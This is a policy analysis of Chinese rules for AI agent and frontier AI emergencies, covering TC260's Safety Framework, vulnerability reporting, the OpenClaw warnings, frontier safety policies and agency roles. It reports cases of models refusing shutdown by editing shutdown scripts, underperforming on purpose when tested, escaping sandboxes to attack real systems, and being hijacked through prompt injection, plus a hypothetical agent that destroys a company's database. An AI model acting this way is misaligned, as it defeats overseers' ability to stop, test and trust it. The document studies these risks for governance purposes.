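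On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on agents in general, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The policy's Chinese title translates as "Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents". It both promotes and regulates agents, and is part of a wider programme to spread AI through the economy.

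The passage most relevant to emergencies is about improving the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour by agents. For example, if a travel company's agent misread an instruction and started cancelling customers' flights, monitoring software would detect the unusual number of cancellations and pause the agent until an employee had checked them. The company would then withdraw the agent's access to the booking system and use its records to restore the bookings.

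Recovery is the hardest part, because some actions can't be undone. If an agent cancels a flight booking by mistake, the airline may resell the seats, and a payment sent to a stranger's account may be impossible to recover. A careful developer would make the agent ask for approval before taking irreversible actions and log everything it changes.

The policy probably does not oblige any developer to do this. The Reuters report in The Straits Times describes the passage as a requirement for developers, but the bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, supports a weaker reading. The passage calls for developing security tools and improving these abilities without specifying who must do so or by when, and it appears in a chapter on strengthening the foundations for development, next to research on agent software.

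The policy's basic principles are firmer, making safety, reliability and trustworthiness "bottom-line requirements" from research to deployment. But implementation opinions rank below departmental measures, and regulators would need another legal basis to fine a company that lacked a way to block its agent. If the agent caused a serious cybersecurity incident, the Cybersecurity Law and the Reporting Measures would provide that basis.

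The policy also goes further than TC260's emergency guide by listing "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Given the other risks on the list, the phrase may refer more to an agent that malfunctions at work than to one that escapes and resists shutdown. The policy also says users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. That would help in the travel company's case only if someone was watching the agent, and companies often use agents to avoid having to watch the work.

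### Plans for mandatory agent standards

A mandatory standard could turn some of these aims into enforceable duties. Under China's Standardisation Law, companies may not sell products or provide services that do not meet a mandatory standard. A standard could, for example, require every agent with access to a payment system to have a working stop function and to keep logs for investigators.

The plan for mandatory standards still appears to be at an early stage. In the text published by Sinocism, the May policy supports drafting them in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, but that passage gives no deadline and doesn't specify what the standards should contain. It also suggests separate rules for sensitive sectors rather than one safety standard for all agents, so an agent that writes software or manages a cloud company's servers might not be covered at first.

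Companies that want detailed rules before then can use voluntary standards such as the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025). This association standard has applied since 10 October 2025, but companies don't have to adopt it unless a contract or another rule requires it.

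## What the AI Safety Governance Framework says about emergencies

The Safety Framework is TC260's general, non-binding guide to the risks of AI and how to manage them. TC260 released the latest version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. Unlike the Generative AI Emergency Guidelines, the framework covers loss of control and calls for an emergency response system that would help prevent it.

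TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the text in both Chinese and English. It begins with principles and a classification of risks, followed by technical countermeasures, governance measures and safety guidelines. Its appendices cover risk grading, the management of agents, and trustworthy AI.

### Changes from 1.0 to 3.0

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
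| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | TC260 | TC260 and CNCERT | TC260 |
| Main additions | Risks in the technology and its use | Wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics | Risks from agents and robots |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk | Five levels, with detailed rules by industry to follow |
| Safety guidelines arranged by | Audience | Stage of the life cycle | Stage of the life cycle |
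| Loss of control | A possible future risk | One of the principles | One of the principles, with reported cases of models evading control |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already contained the basic parts of an emergency system. It called for tracking vulnerabilities, threats and incidents in AI products, and for a system through which developers and service providers could report and share this information. It also called for emergency plans and drills, and asked service providers to report incidents to the authorities promptly. Users in critical fields should be able to switch to manual or traditional methods after an accident. For example, a hospital that used AI to schedule operations would need staff who could still schedule them by hand.

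The first version of the guidelines had separate advice for developers, service providers and users, while version 2.0 follows an AI system through its life cycle, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes this as a move away from a static list of risks. The new structure suits a laboratory that trains, deploys and runs its own model, but it is less convenient when a laboratory, a cloud provider and a hospital share one system, because each has to work out which advice applies to it.

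Version 3.0 keeps the life-cycle order, with guidelines for developing models and for deploying, operating and using applications. Its main change is its attention to agents. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that large models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks, so an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

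### Loss of control and self-improvement

The first version listed loss of control as a future possibility, in which AI systems obtain outside resources, copy themselves and seek power. The second made preventing it a principle. In version 3.0, the principle's English title is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". It calls for stronger safeguards against agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always stays "under human control".

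Xi Jinping asked for the same three elements (monitoring, warning and emergency response) in April 2025, so the principle is probably based on his instruction. The Chinese sentence has no subject, so it doesn't specify who should build this system, who would run it or who could order a laboratory to shut down a model.

In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (a literal translation) about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The warning is striking in a document prepared under the CAC's guidance, but the preface includes no procedure for when a laboratory should pause or whom it should contact if its model begins designing its own successor.

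Version 3.0 is more concrete about models that resist control. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour cites industry reports that some models refused to stop after a user ordered a shutdown, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Others performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested. Some also broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust.

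These cases matter because most emergency plans assume that the off switch works. If an agent can edit the script that stops it, the company needs another way to stop it, for instance by cutting the power or network connection from a system that the agent can't reach. The company would also have to test this in a drill, preferably without the model detecting that it is a drill.

A separate entry covers agents that attack computer systems on their own initiative. An agent with a legitimate task may decide that breaking into a system is the best way to complete it, and TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. Monitoring for hostile outsiders might miss such an attack, since it would start inside the company from an account with valid access. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for vigilance about the same danger on 1 September,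 mentioning frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

### What each group is asked to do

The table sorts the main emergency provisions by the group that would carry them out. The last column gives one version that contains each provision, though others may too.

| Group | Provision | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
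| Government | Improve rules and standards, and strengthen monitoring and assessment | 3.0 |
| Authorities, with developers and service providers | Share information on risks and incidents, prepare emergency plans and hold drills | 1.0 |
| Service providers | Report incidents and vulnerabilities promptly | 1.0 |
| Companies that develop or apply AI | Set up internal procedures for finding, locating and handling problems | 3.0 |
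| Organisations that build or run agents | Give each agent its own identity and as few access rights as possible, require human approval for high-risk actions, and clean up after retiring it | 3.0 |
| Users in critical fields | Keep the ability to switch to manual or traditional methods | 1.0 |

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, says that 3.0 divides responsibility between government and companies, with companies carrying the main share and expected to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal from service. It also quotes Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, who wants industry bodies to pass incident news and warnings to security firms and companies that use AI. This could be faster than waiting for an official notice, but it would depend on companies admitting their accidents to an association that includes their competitors.

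The appendix on agents has the most practical measures for human takeover and shutdown. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a commentary published by the Korean news site OhmyNews, compares them to how a company manages its staff. An agent receives an identity and limited powers, needs human approval for risky actions, and loses its credentials when it is taken out of service.

Suppose an AI agent at a software company starts deleting customer databases during routine maintenance. If the agent has its own identity, the security team can see that it is responsible and suspend only its account. Narrow access rights limit how many databases it can reach, and requiring a person to approve every deletion might prevent the accident.

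Under the framework, organisations should revoke a retired agent's credentials and remove any processes it has left running. The same steps would make sense after an emergency shutdown, because the agent might have scheduled a task to run later or stored a password that another program could use.

Recovery is especially difficult with open models, whose weights anyone can download. TC260 points out that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't update or repair every copy. If researchers found a dangerous flaw, the developer could publish a warning and fix the version on its own servers, but thousands of other copies could keep running unchanged. This is a serious gap for China because, as Outlook India notes, its developers increasingly promote open-weight models.

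Version 3.0 also lists poor explainability as a risk, because faults are hard to correct quickly or trace to their causes when people can't follow a model's reasoning. After an accident with a frontier model, the company might therefore not know the cause for some time.

The Framework does not detail how companies should respond to an emergency. A Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq recommends a special response procedure for AI agents, covering accidents such as mistaken transactions and misdirected e-mails. It refers companies to the Generative AI Emergency Guidelines as a model.

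### How the risk grading works

The framework grades risks so that companies and regulators can match their precautions to the danger. SESEC lists five levels in version 2.0: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on three criteria, which 3.0 retains:

- **The application scenario**, or what people use the system for. Controlling a chemical plant is riskier than recommending films.
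- **The level of intelligence**, which presumably includes how much the system can do without human help.
- **The scale of use**. The same fault does more damage in a million homes than in one office.

The criteria work well for most commercial products, but they can conflict when applied to a frontier model. Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to design and run training experiments for its next model. The agent's level of intelligence is very high, but only 40 engineers use it, and the scenario is research inside one company. Someone who weighed the three criteria equally might call the risk "considerable", but anyone who took the preface's warning about self-improvement seriously would probably call it "extremely serious", because the agent could influence every later model the laboratory builds.

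The grade would be easier to determine if the laboratory sold the same agent to electricity companies in 20 provinces. The scenario would be critical infrastructure and the scale would be large, so the agent would be in one of the top two levels under all three criteria. The companies would have good reason to insist on human approval for switching operations and to practise running the grid without the agent.

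More precise rules may settle such cases. SESEC reports that TC260 was inviting experts to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 of the framework envisages detailed rules for individual industries. For example, a hospital regulator could decide which uses of AI in surgery count as major risks.

### Risk grades and incident grades

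Chinese documents use similar words for risk grades, which estimate what could go wrong, and incident grades, which measure what has gone wrong. For example, "major" appears in both scales.

| | Risk grade | Incident grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When someone assigns it | Before anything has happened | Once an incident has begun |
| Document | Safety Framework | Reporting Measures or Generative AI Emergency Guidelines |
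| Number of levels | Five | Four |
| Basis | Scenario, intelligence and scale of use | Mostly the damage and the effect on society |
| Purpose | Choosing precautions | Deciding on reports and the response |

The two grades can differ widely for the same system. A simple translation app with a low risk grade would cause a major incident if it exposed the personal data of 12 million people. The laboratory's research agent might have the highest risk grade, but its escape to an outside server might count as only a general incident if it did no damage.

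One improvement would be to let the risk grade influence the incident grade, so that any escape by a system in the top risk level triggered an immediate report. The framework can't do this by itself because it can't change the thresholds in the Reporting Measures. Officials could achieve something similar through the Measures' open criterion by treating a high risk grade as evidence of a threat to national security, but only after learning of the escape.

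SESEC numbers the risk levels from 1 for low to 5 for extremely serious, while Level 1 in TC260's emergency guide is the most serious kind of incident. A company that uses both scales should write out the names of the levels in its emergency plan to avoid confusion.

### Who wrote it, and CNCERT's part

TC260 issued all three versions of the framework under the CAC's guidance. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, list CNCERT as a co-publisher of version 2.0, but only TC260 appears on the cover of version 3.0.

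The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that helped TC260 compile the new version. It says other specialist institutions, research institutes and companies also took part. OhmyNews puts the total at 26 organisations, so CNCERT may well have been one of them.

CNCERT still works on AI guidance. It helped draft TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI applications, together with the MEM's big data centre, large banks and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Its absence from the cover of 3.0 therefore looks more like a change in who coordinated the drafting than a loss of its technical role. The omission does not affect CNCERT's duties in an emergency, which come from other documents.

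### What a non-binding framework can do

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described version 3.0 of the framework as a set of recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). In its statement on version 2.0, the CAC also gave the framework an international purpose, referring to governance across borders, sectors and industries, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

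Wen Yuheng still expects the framework to have some force inside China. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he calls it a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. If an agent caused an accident and the CAC examined its developer, officials could ask why the developer had ignored the advice on human approval, though they couldn't fine it for that alone.

Sheehan and Singer agree that the framework isn't binding, but they see it as useful evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks about risk, and as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Their reading of version 2.0 has held up fairly well. The grading standard that SESEC mentions takes up one of the framework's ideas, and Outlook India reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, believes the agent standard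 would be the first of its kind in the world.

Tse also says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but frame and prioritize them differently. Version 3.0 of the framework supports him on both points. Its cases of models that deceive testers or refuse to shut down would be familiar to any American safety researcher, but it also lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. The framework covers so many concerns that it is hard to tell how much weight the authorities give to loss of control.

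The framework is an even less certain guide to what would happen in an emergency. It can't oblige a laboratory to report an escaped model or put the CAC or any other agency in command. It also can't excuse a company from penalties set by law. OhmyNews reports that 3.0 proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision, with conditions for exemption from liability. A company that had an accident in such a sandbox would still need a binding rule or a decision by the authorities to protect it.

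The mandatory agent standard could adopt the framework's measures on identity, access rights and human approval. A duty to report an agent's escape would fit better in the Reporting Measures, where the CAC could add it to the definition of an incident or to the grading guidelines.

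## How dangers are detected before an incident is reported

Chinese authorities can learn about a dangerous AI system before it causes damage, mainly from reports of software flaws and from checks done before a public launch. Both channels work best for products that outsiders can use. A model used only by its developer's staff could become very dangerous without any regulator knowing.

### The duty to report software flaws

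Companies that supply software or hardware in China must report security flaws in their products to MIIT within two days. MIIT, the CAC and the MPS imposed this duty in a binding departmental measure issued in July 2021, which doesn't mention AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists the measure as in force since 1 September 2021. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), the CAC coordinates the system and MIIT manages it overall. The police pursue people who use flaws to commit crimes.

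Legal guides disagree about whom the two-day deadline binds. Chambers applies it to network operators, which would include almost any company with a website. The law firm Garrigues and Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, apply it only to suppliers of network products. The narrower reading is very probably right, because The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* traces the deadline to Article 7, which is about vendors. On that reading, if a hospital found a flaw in its scheduling software, the deadline would apply to the software's supplier.

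Suppose a Chinese company sells a customer-service agent built on an open-source program, and an engineer discovers that a stranger can make the agent reveal passwords. The company must act immediately and verify the flaw. If the flaw is in the open-source program, the company must also tell that program's developers at once. The company then has two days to report the flaw to MIIT's platform. These duties apply even if nobody has stolen a password, so MIIT can learn of the danger before an incident occurs.

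According to Duan and Xie's Chinese version, the measure covers software in general, so an agent or a downloadable model would presumably count as a product. It is less clear whether a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards counts as a "vulnerability", since the drafters were thinking of faulty code. A model's ability to design pathogens is not a flaw in this sense. The measure also would not normally cover a model that the developer hasn't supplied to anyone.

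Security firms and independent researchers can also submit AI vulnerabilities to a specialised database set up by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute. But CAICT's report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says the industry has no agreed procedure for finding, reporting, assessing and repairing AI risks. Information about these risks is scattered among companies, and some keep spreading because nobody assesses them in time or repairs them fully.

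Some American analysts distrust the whole system. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS uses vulnerabilities submitted to the government for cyberespionage. Cary and Del Rosso note in *Sleight of hand* (2023) that analysts had raised concerns before the measure took effect. The commission is hardly neutral, but the suspicion alone could make a foreign AI company reluctant to tell the Chinese government about a flaw it hadn't yet fixed.

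### Official warnings about OpenClaw

MIIT, CNCERT and the CAC can also warn the public without waiting for a reportable incident. Their 2026 warnings about OpenClaw are the best AI example so far. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Chinese users call "Lobster", connects messaging services to large language models and can operate its user's computer.

MIIT's National Vulnerability Database, which also receives the two-day reports, issued the first of these warnings on 5 February. It warned that OpenClaw's default settings or careless configuration could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks, according to CGTN (2026). It also warned, in a passage translated by Zhang and colleagues, that an agent which runs continuously, makes its own decisions and calls on outside resources might carry out unauthorised operations because of misleading instructions, configuration defects or a malicious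 takeover.

CNCERT followed with a warning on 10 March that anyone who broke into the OpenClaw agent could easily take full control of the computer. It added that improper installation and use had already led to serious security problems (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026). ThaiCERT, Thailand's response team, passed the alert on to its own users. Its *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) highlights the danger to finance and energy and describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

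A day after CNCERT's alert, MIIT's platform published "six dos and six don'ts" for users. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists official updates, as little exposure to the internet as possible and minimal access rights among the recommendations. The text on Huanqiu shows that agent providers and cybersecurity firms helped to write the advice, which differs by use:

- **Offices** should run the agent on a separate part of the network, away from critical production systems. They should test it first, keep complete logs and ban copies that nobody has approved.
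- **Software developers and IT staff** should preferably run it in a virtual machine or sandbox. They should never give it administrator rights, should block a list of dangerous commands and should have a person approve important operations.

The guidelines also cover personal assistants and financial trading. A separate notice for industrial companies, also on Huanqiu, warns that OpenClaw may ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong commands, which could stop a production line, destroy equipment or cause a workplace accident. The notice cites more than 80 known vulnerabilities and says factories should not, in principle, give the agent system-level rights.

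The CAC commented later and in more general terms. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, warned that attackers could turn agents such as OpenClaw into "covert accomplices" for breaking into networks and stealing information, according to Global Times. She also said many plugins for such agents had security problems.

The authorities moved fairly quickly, issuing detailed advice for each kind of user five weeks after the first warning. The advice was practical, and much of it would limit the damage if an agent simply made a mistake. But it didn't bind ordinary users, and the restrictions on state-owned companies and government agencies were a separate step.

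OpenClaw's dangers were also easy to detect. Its code was public and thousands of people were using it, so CNCERT or any security firm could install a copy and look for problems. They can't do this with a model that runs only on a laboratory's own servers.

### What registration reveals

Registration gives regulators some information about a model before the public can use it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and registration for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators would normally see the company's documents on its training data and monitoring, and the results of its tests against the 31 risks in TC260's recommended standard.

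If a chatbot often produced separatist slogans or discriminated against older job applicants, the tests should reveal it, and the CAC could refuse to register the service until the company fixed it. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current requirements mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A model could therefore do well on the tests for all 31 risks and still be able to plan a cyberattack on a power company.

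Registration also happens once, while developers keep changing their models afterwards. CAICT advises companies to reassess the risks after any major change to an AI system. This is advice on internal management, so regulators wouldn't necessarily see the result.

State-linked researchers test for dangerous abilities outside the registration process. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. Such tests could give the authorities warning, but testers need access to the model, and no rule seems to give them that before its release.

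### Models used only inside a company

No Chinese rule appears to require developers to report regularly to the authorities on what their unreleased models can do. The Interim Measures don't cover purely internal use, and the duty to report vulnerabilities applies to products a company supplies.

| Stage of the model | What the authorities would normally see |
| --- | --- |
| In training | Nothing about its abilities |
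| In use by the developer's own staff | Nothing, unless it causes a reportable incident or an emergency |
| Before a public launch | Documents on data and monitoring, and the results of the safety assessment |
| In public use | Vulnerability reports, user complaints and whatever outside testers find |

A laboratory could finish training a model in March, let its engineers use it to write software from April, and apply for registration in October. For those six months, the model could have access to the company's code and servers while regulators had no reason to know it existed. If the laboratory never launched a service based on the model, regulators might never find out.

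A cloud company that rents out servers might also notice a danger. It can see how much computing power a customer uses, but normally not what the customer's model can do. An engineer could call the CAC's hotline. Under the Emergency Response Law, the laboratory would have to report any signs it saw of an approaching emergency, and officials could then demand information. These channels all depend on somebody inside or close to the laboratory recognising the danger and being willing to report it.

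### What companies have promised

Voluntary commitments fill a small part of this gap. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to assess models before release, test them throughout their life cycle and deal promptly with vulnerabilities and other risks. According to CAICT, which drafted the commitments, 22 companies have now signed.

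In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of how they carry out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams, methods for attacking their own models, and emergency procedures. An updated version of the commitments that month added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the term is vague and could cover much else.

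The companies have been less open about test results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't disclosed what it found.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, joined 17 others in pledging to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By December 2025, none of the three had published the safety framework that the pledge called for. In all, eight of the 20 signatories, including some outside China, hadn't kept the commitment.

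### The case for frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues want China to turn promises of this kind into a condition for registration. They think China's emergency system lacks technical methods for its first two phases, prevention and monitoring, in the case of AI catastrophes, which they define as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. For example, TC260's emergency guide tells companies to watch a model's inputs and outputs, but this may reveal a dangerous ability only after somebody has used it.

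Frontier safety policies are meant to provide the missing methods. A developer tests its models at set intervals and, if one crosses a threshold, applies safeguards it chose in advance. Zhang and colleagues compare the tests to the China Earthquake Administration's sensors, which detect tremors in time to send a warning.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that could serve as a template for such a policy. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. If a developer's new model did much better than its predecessor on tests of laboratory knowledge and approached the yellow line, the developer would add protections and get further approval before continuing. If the model crossed the red line, the developer might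 have to stop its release or even its further development.

The argument for setting thresholds in advance is strong. A company that has spent a year and a lot of money on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad test result, and a written rule makes this harder. Thresholds also let people prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on how likely it is.

The proposal's main weakness is that it ties the policy to registration, which covers only public services. A model can be most dangerous to its own developer before launch, and a laboratory could register its chatbot with an excellent safety policy while using a far more capable model internally. Zhang and colleagues also suggest writing the duty into a future AI law, which would be better because a law could cover development as well as release.

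### Who would verify the tests

The proposal leaves much of the testing to developers, who might have to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on every new frontier model and report the results. Regulators could let developers set their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards for particular levels of risk. Zhang and colleagues admit that self-auditing can lead to secrecy and underreporting, and that government systems can become rigid.

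An independent laboratory, such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could repeat the most important tests. CAICT already runs a safety benchmark with more than 30 partner organisations and over a million test items. But it says that the industry hasn't agreed on test methods, data or measures, and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. If a developer's test put a model just below a threshold and CAICT's put it just above, regulators would have no agreed way to decide which result was right.

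The model could also distort the result. CAICT cites research in which some models behaved more safely when they detected that they were being tested. It describes possible remedies, such as disguising a test as an ordinary task to bring out hidden abilities, or monitoring the model's written reasoning. A one-off examination before registration would probably miss some of this behaviour, so thorough verification would require access to the model over a longer period.

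Companies can also weaken their own policies. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that one company couldn't solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues treat the change as a reason to write such policies into binding rules.

### Whether a crossed threshold must be reported

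Developers currently have no clear duty to report a model that crosses a dangerous threshold. An unused ability isn't an incident under the Reporting Measures, and a high risk grade in the Safety Framework doesn't trigger a report.

The proposal would only partly change this. Regulators would receive the results of the tests before registration, but Zhang and colleagues don't set a deadline for companies to report that a model has crossed a threshold later, or that a model they never release has crossed one. They recommend special communication channels between developers and the authorities, and cite foreign companies as examples. In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind promised to share information with the authorities when a model reached a critical level of capability, and Anthropic made a similar promise in its May 2025 policy.

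A Chinese rule could go further by requiring developers to report to the CAC within, say, two days of any test that shows a model has crossed a threshold, whether or not they plan to release it. Software suppliers must already report flaws within two days, even though those flaws may be far less dangerous.

### How foreign rules compare

The European Union, California and New York have rules specifically for serious incidents with advanced AI models. Most of the foreign details in the table come from Zhang and colleagues.

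| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's Reporting Measures | A cybersecurity incident at the "relatively large" level or above | 1 hour if critical infrastructure is involved, 2 hours for central Party and state bodies, 4 hours for others |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
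| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU Code sets further deadlines for other kinds of harm. It is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Those that don't sign must show this another way. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

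China requires much faster reporting when an AI system damages computer networks. If an agent permanently disabled a power grid's control system, the Chinese operator would have one hour to report it, compared with two days under the EU Code. China's deadlines are shorter partly because they are meant to get officials involved while the damage is still spreading. The first report can be very short.

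The foreign rules cover more of the dangers particular to frontier AI. The EU Code requires developers to address risks including loss of control and attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and SB 53 covers similar dangers. In China, a company whose chatbot had helped someone build a biological weapon would have only the vaguer duty to report illegal users, and it might not have to report an escaped model that had done no damage. Whether the foreign rules would require a report of such an escape depends on their exact definitions.

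California and New York also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework before anything goes wrong, so outsiders can learn which tests a company has promised to run. Chinese developers have no such duty. The maximum penalties are similar, at 1 million dollars under California's SB 53, 3 million dollars for repeated violations under New York's RAISE Act, and 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars) under China's Cybersecurity Law.

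Companies may also be more honest under the EU Code than in China, because the Code doesn't treat reporting a serious incident as admitting wrongdoing. In China, the authorities decide whether to be lenient with companies that report on time. An engineer who isn't sure that a model has really escaped might find it easier to report under the EU rule.

### The proposed supervision platform

In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to supervise AI security. The platform would strengthen risk monitoring and provide early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen made the proposal in a magazine published by the CAC. He also asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and faster work on laws covering the research, development and use of AI.

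HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* adds that Chen wanted the authorities to publish regular guides for companies and government departments on preventing AI risks. The OpenClaw advice could serve as a template. Neither account says who would run the platform, when it would start or what information companies would have to supply.

Those details would determine whether the platform could detect a dangerous model early. If it only combined MIIT's vulnerability reports with CNCERT's alerts, officials would get a better overview of products already in use but would still know nothing about models in training. They would learn about those models only if a binding rule required developers to submit their test results.

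The platform's purpose is also uncertain. Most of the six risks in Chen's article concern hostile forces, foreign spies, American technology controls and warfare. A platform designed around them might mainly detect deepfakes and leaked secrets. His ministry might also want to run it, although the CAC and MIIT already have most of the relevant channels.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC called for openness about safety risks. If the planned AI legislation made this openness a duty towards regulators and applied it to unreleased models, a platform like Chen's would have information to use.

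## Which agency would lead in four frontier AI incidents

The CAC would probably lead if a frontier AI system damaged networks or data, and the health authorities would lead if one contributed to an epidemic. No text designates a lead agency for a model that resists its operators but has not yet hurt anyone. The four cases below are hypothetical, and each involves either overlapping rules or a gap in them.

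Leading usually means coordinating. In most emergencies, a province or city commands the response, while a central department connects the different authorities and supplies expertise.

### What each agency can claim

The National Emergency Plan, as released by Xinhua, gives coordinating roles to the CAC, MPS, MEM and the National Health Commission. It does not list MIIT or the MSS, but the list is introduced with "among them", so it is not exhaustive.

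| Agency | What a text assigns to it | What past practice suggests | Where its claim is weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAC | Incidents of cybersecurity, network data security and information security | It can lead joint teams that include the police and state security | Physical or medical harm |
| MPS | Major social safety incidents, crime, supervision of critical infrastructure protection | It punishes companies for poor security as well as catching hackers | Accidents without a suspect |
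| MSS | Counter-espionage | It handles and publicises cases of foreign hacking itself | Cases without a foreign link |
| MIIT | Emergencies on the public internet, data security in industry and telecoms | It was the first to warn about OpenClaw | Harm outside its industries |
| MEM | Workplace accidents and natural disasters | It organises rescue work | Damage that is only digital |
| National Health Commission | Health emergencies | It led the State Council's joint mechanism on Covid-19 | Control of models and networks |

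The best example of a joint team is from July 2021, when the CAC and six other departments, including the MPS and the MSS, sent staff into the ride-hailing company Didi for a cybersecurity review. This was a planned inspection rather than an emergency, but it showed that the CAC could lead a team of police and state security staff inside a technology company.

The 2021 regulations on critical infrastructure come close to ranking the CAC and the MPS in writing. Under Article 3, the CAC coordinates the protection of this infrastructure overall, the MPS guides and supervises it, and MIIT and other departments are responsible for their own fields. Because the article covers protection in general, it would only be a precedent for who commands in an emergency.

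MEM has the weakest claim to lead the response to an AI incident, but it would influence any future plan for one. A department that drafts a national special plan has to consult MEM on how the plan fits with other plans before submitting it for approval.

### Case (a): an agent breaks into another company

A laboratory in Hangzhou is testing how well its new agent finds software flaws. One Saturday night the agent leaves its test environment, enters the systems of a delivery company in Chengdu and destroys the order database. The company loses 8 million yuan.

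Real models have already done something similar during safety tests.

The delivery company would probably notice first, because its orders would stop. The loss makes this a relatively large incident, so the company would have four hours to report it to the CAC's Sichuan branch. The laboratory might find the cause sooner in the agent's logs, but the Reporting Measures don't make clear whether it must report damage to somebody else's network.

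General emergency rules fit the laboratory's case better. Under the National Emergency Plan, the organisation involved in an emergency should report truthfully to the local authorities, and anyone who learns of one should call the police on 110 or use another channel. A company that stays silent can't be punished under the plan. Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law binds companies, but the laboratory could argue that one delivery company's losses are not serious harm to society.

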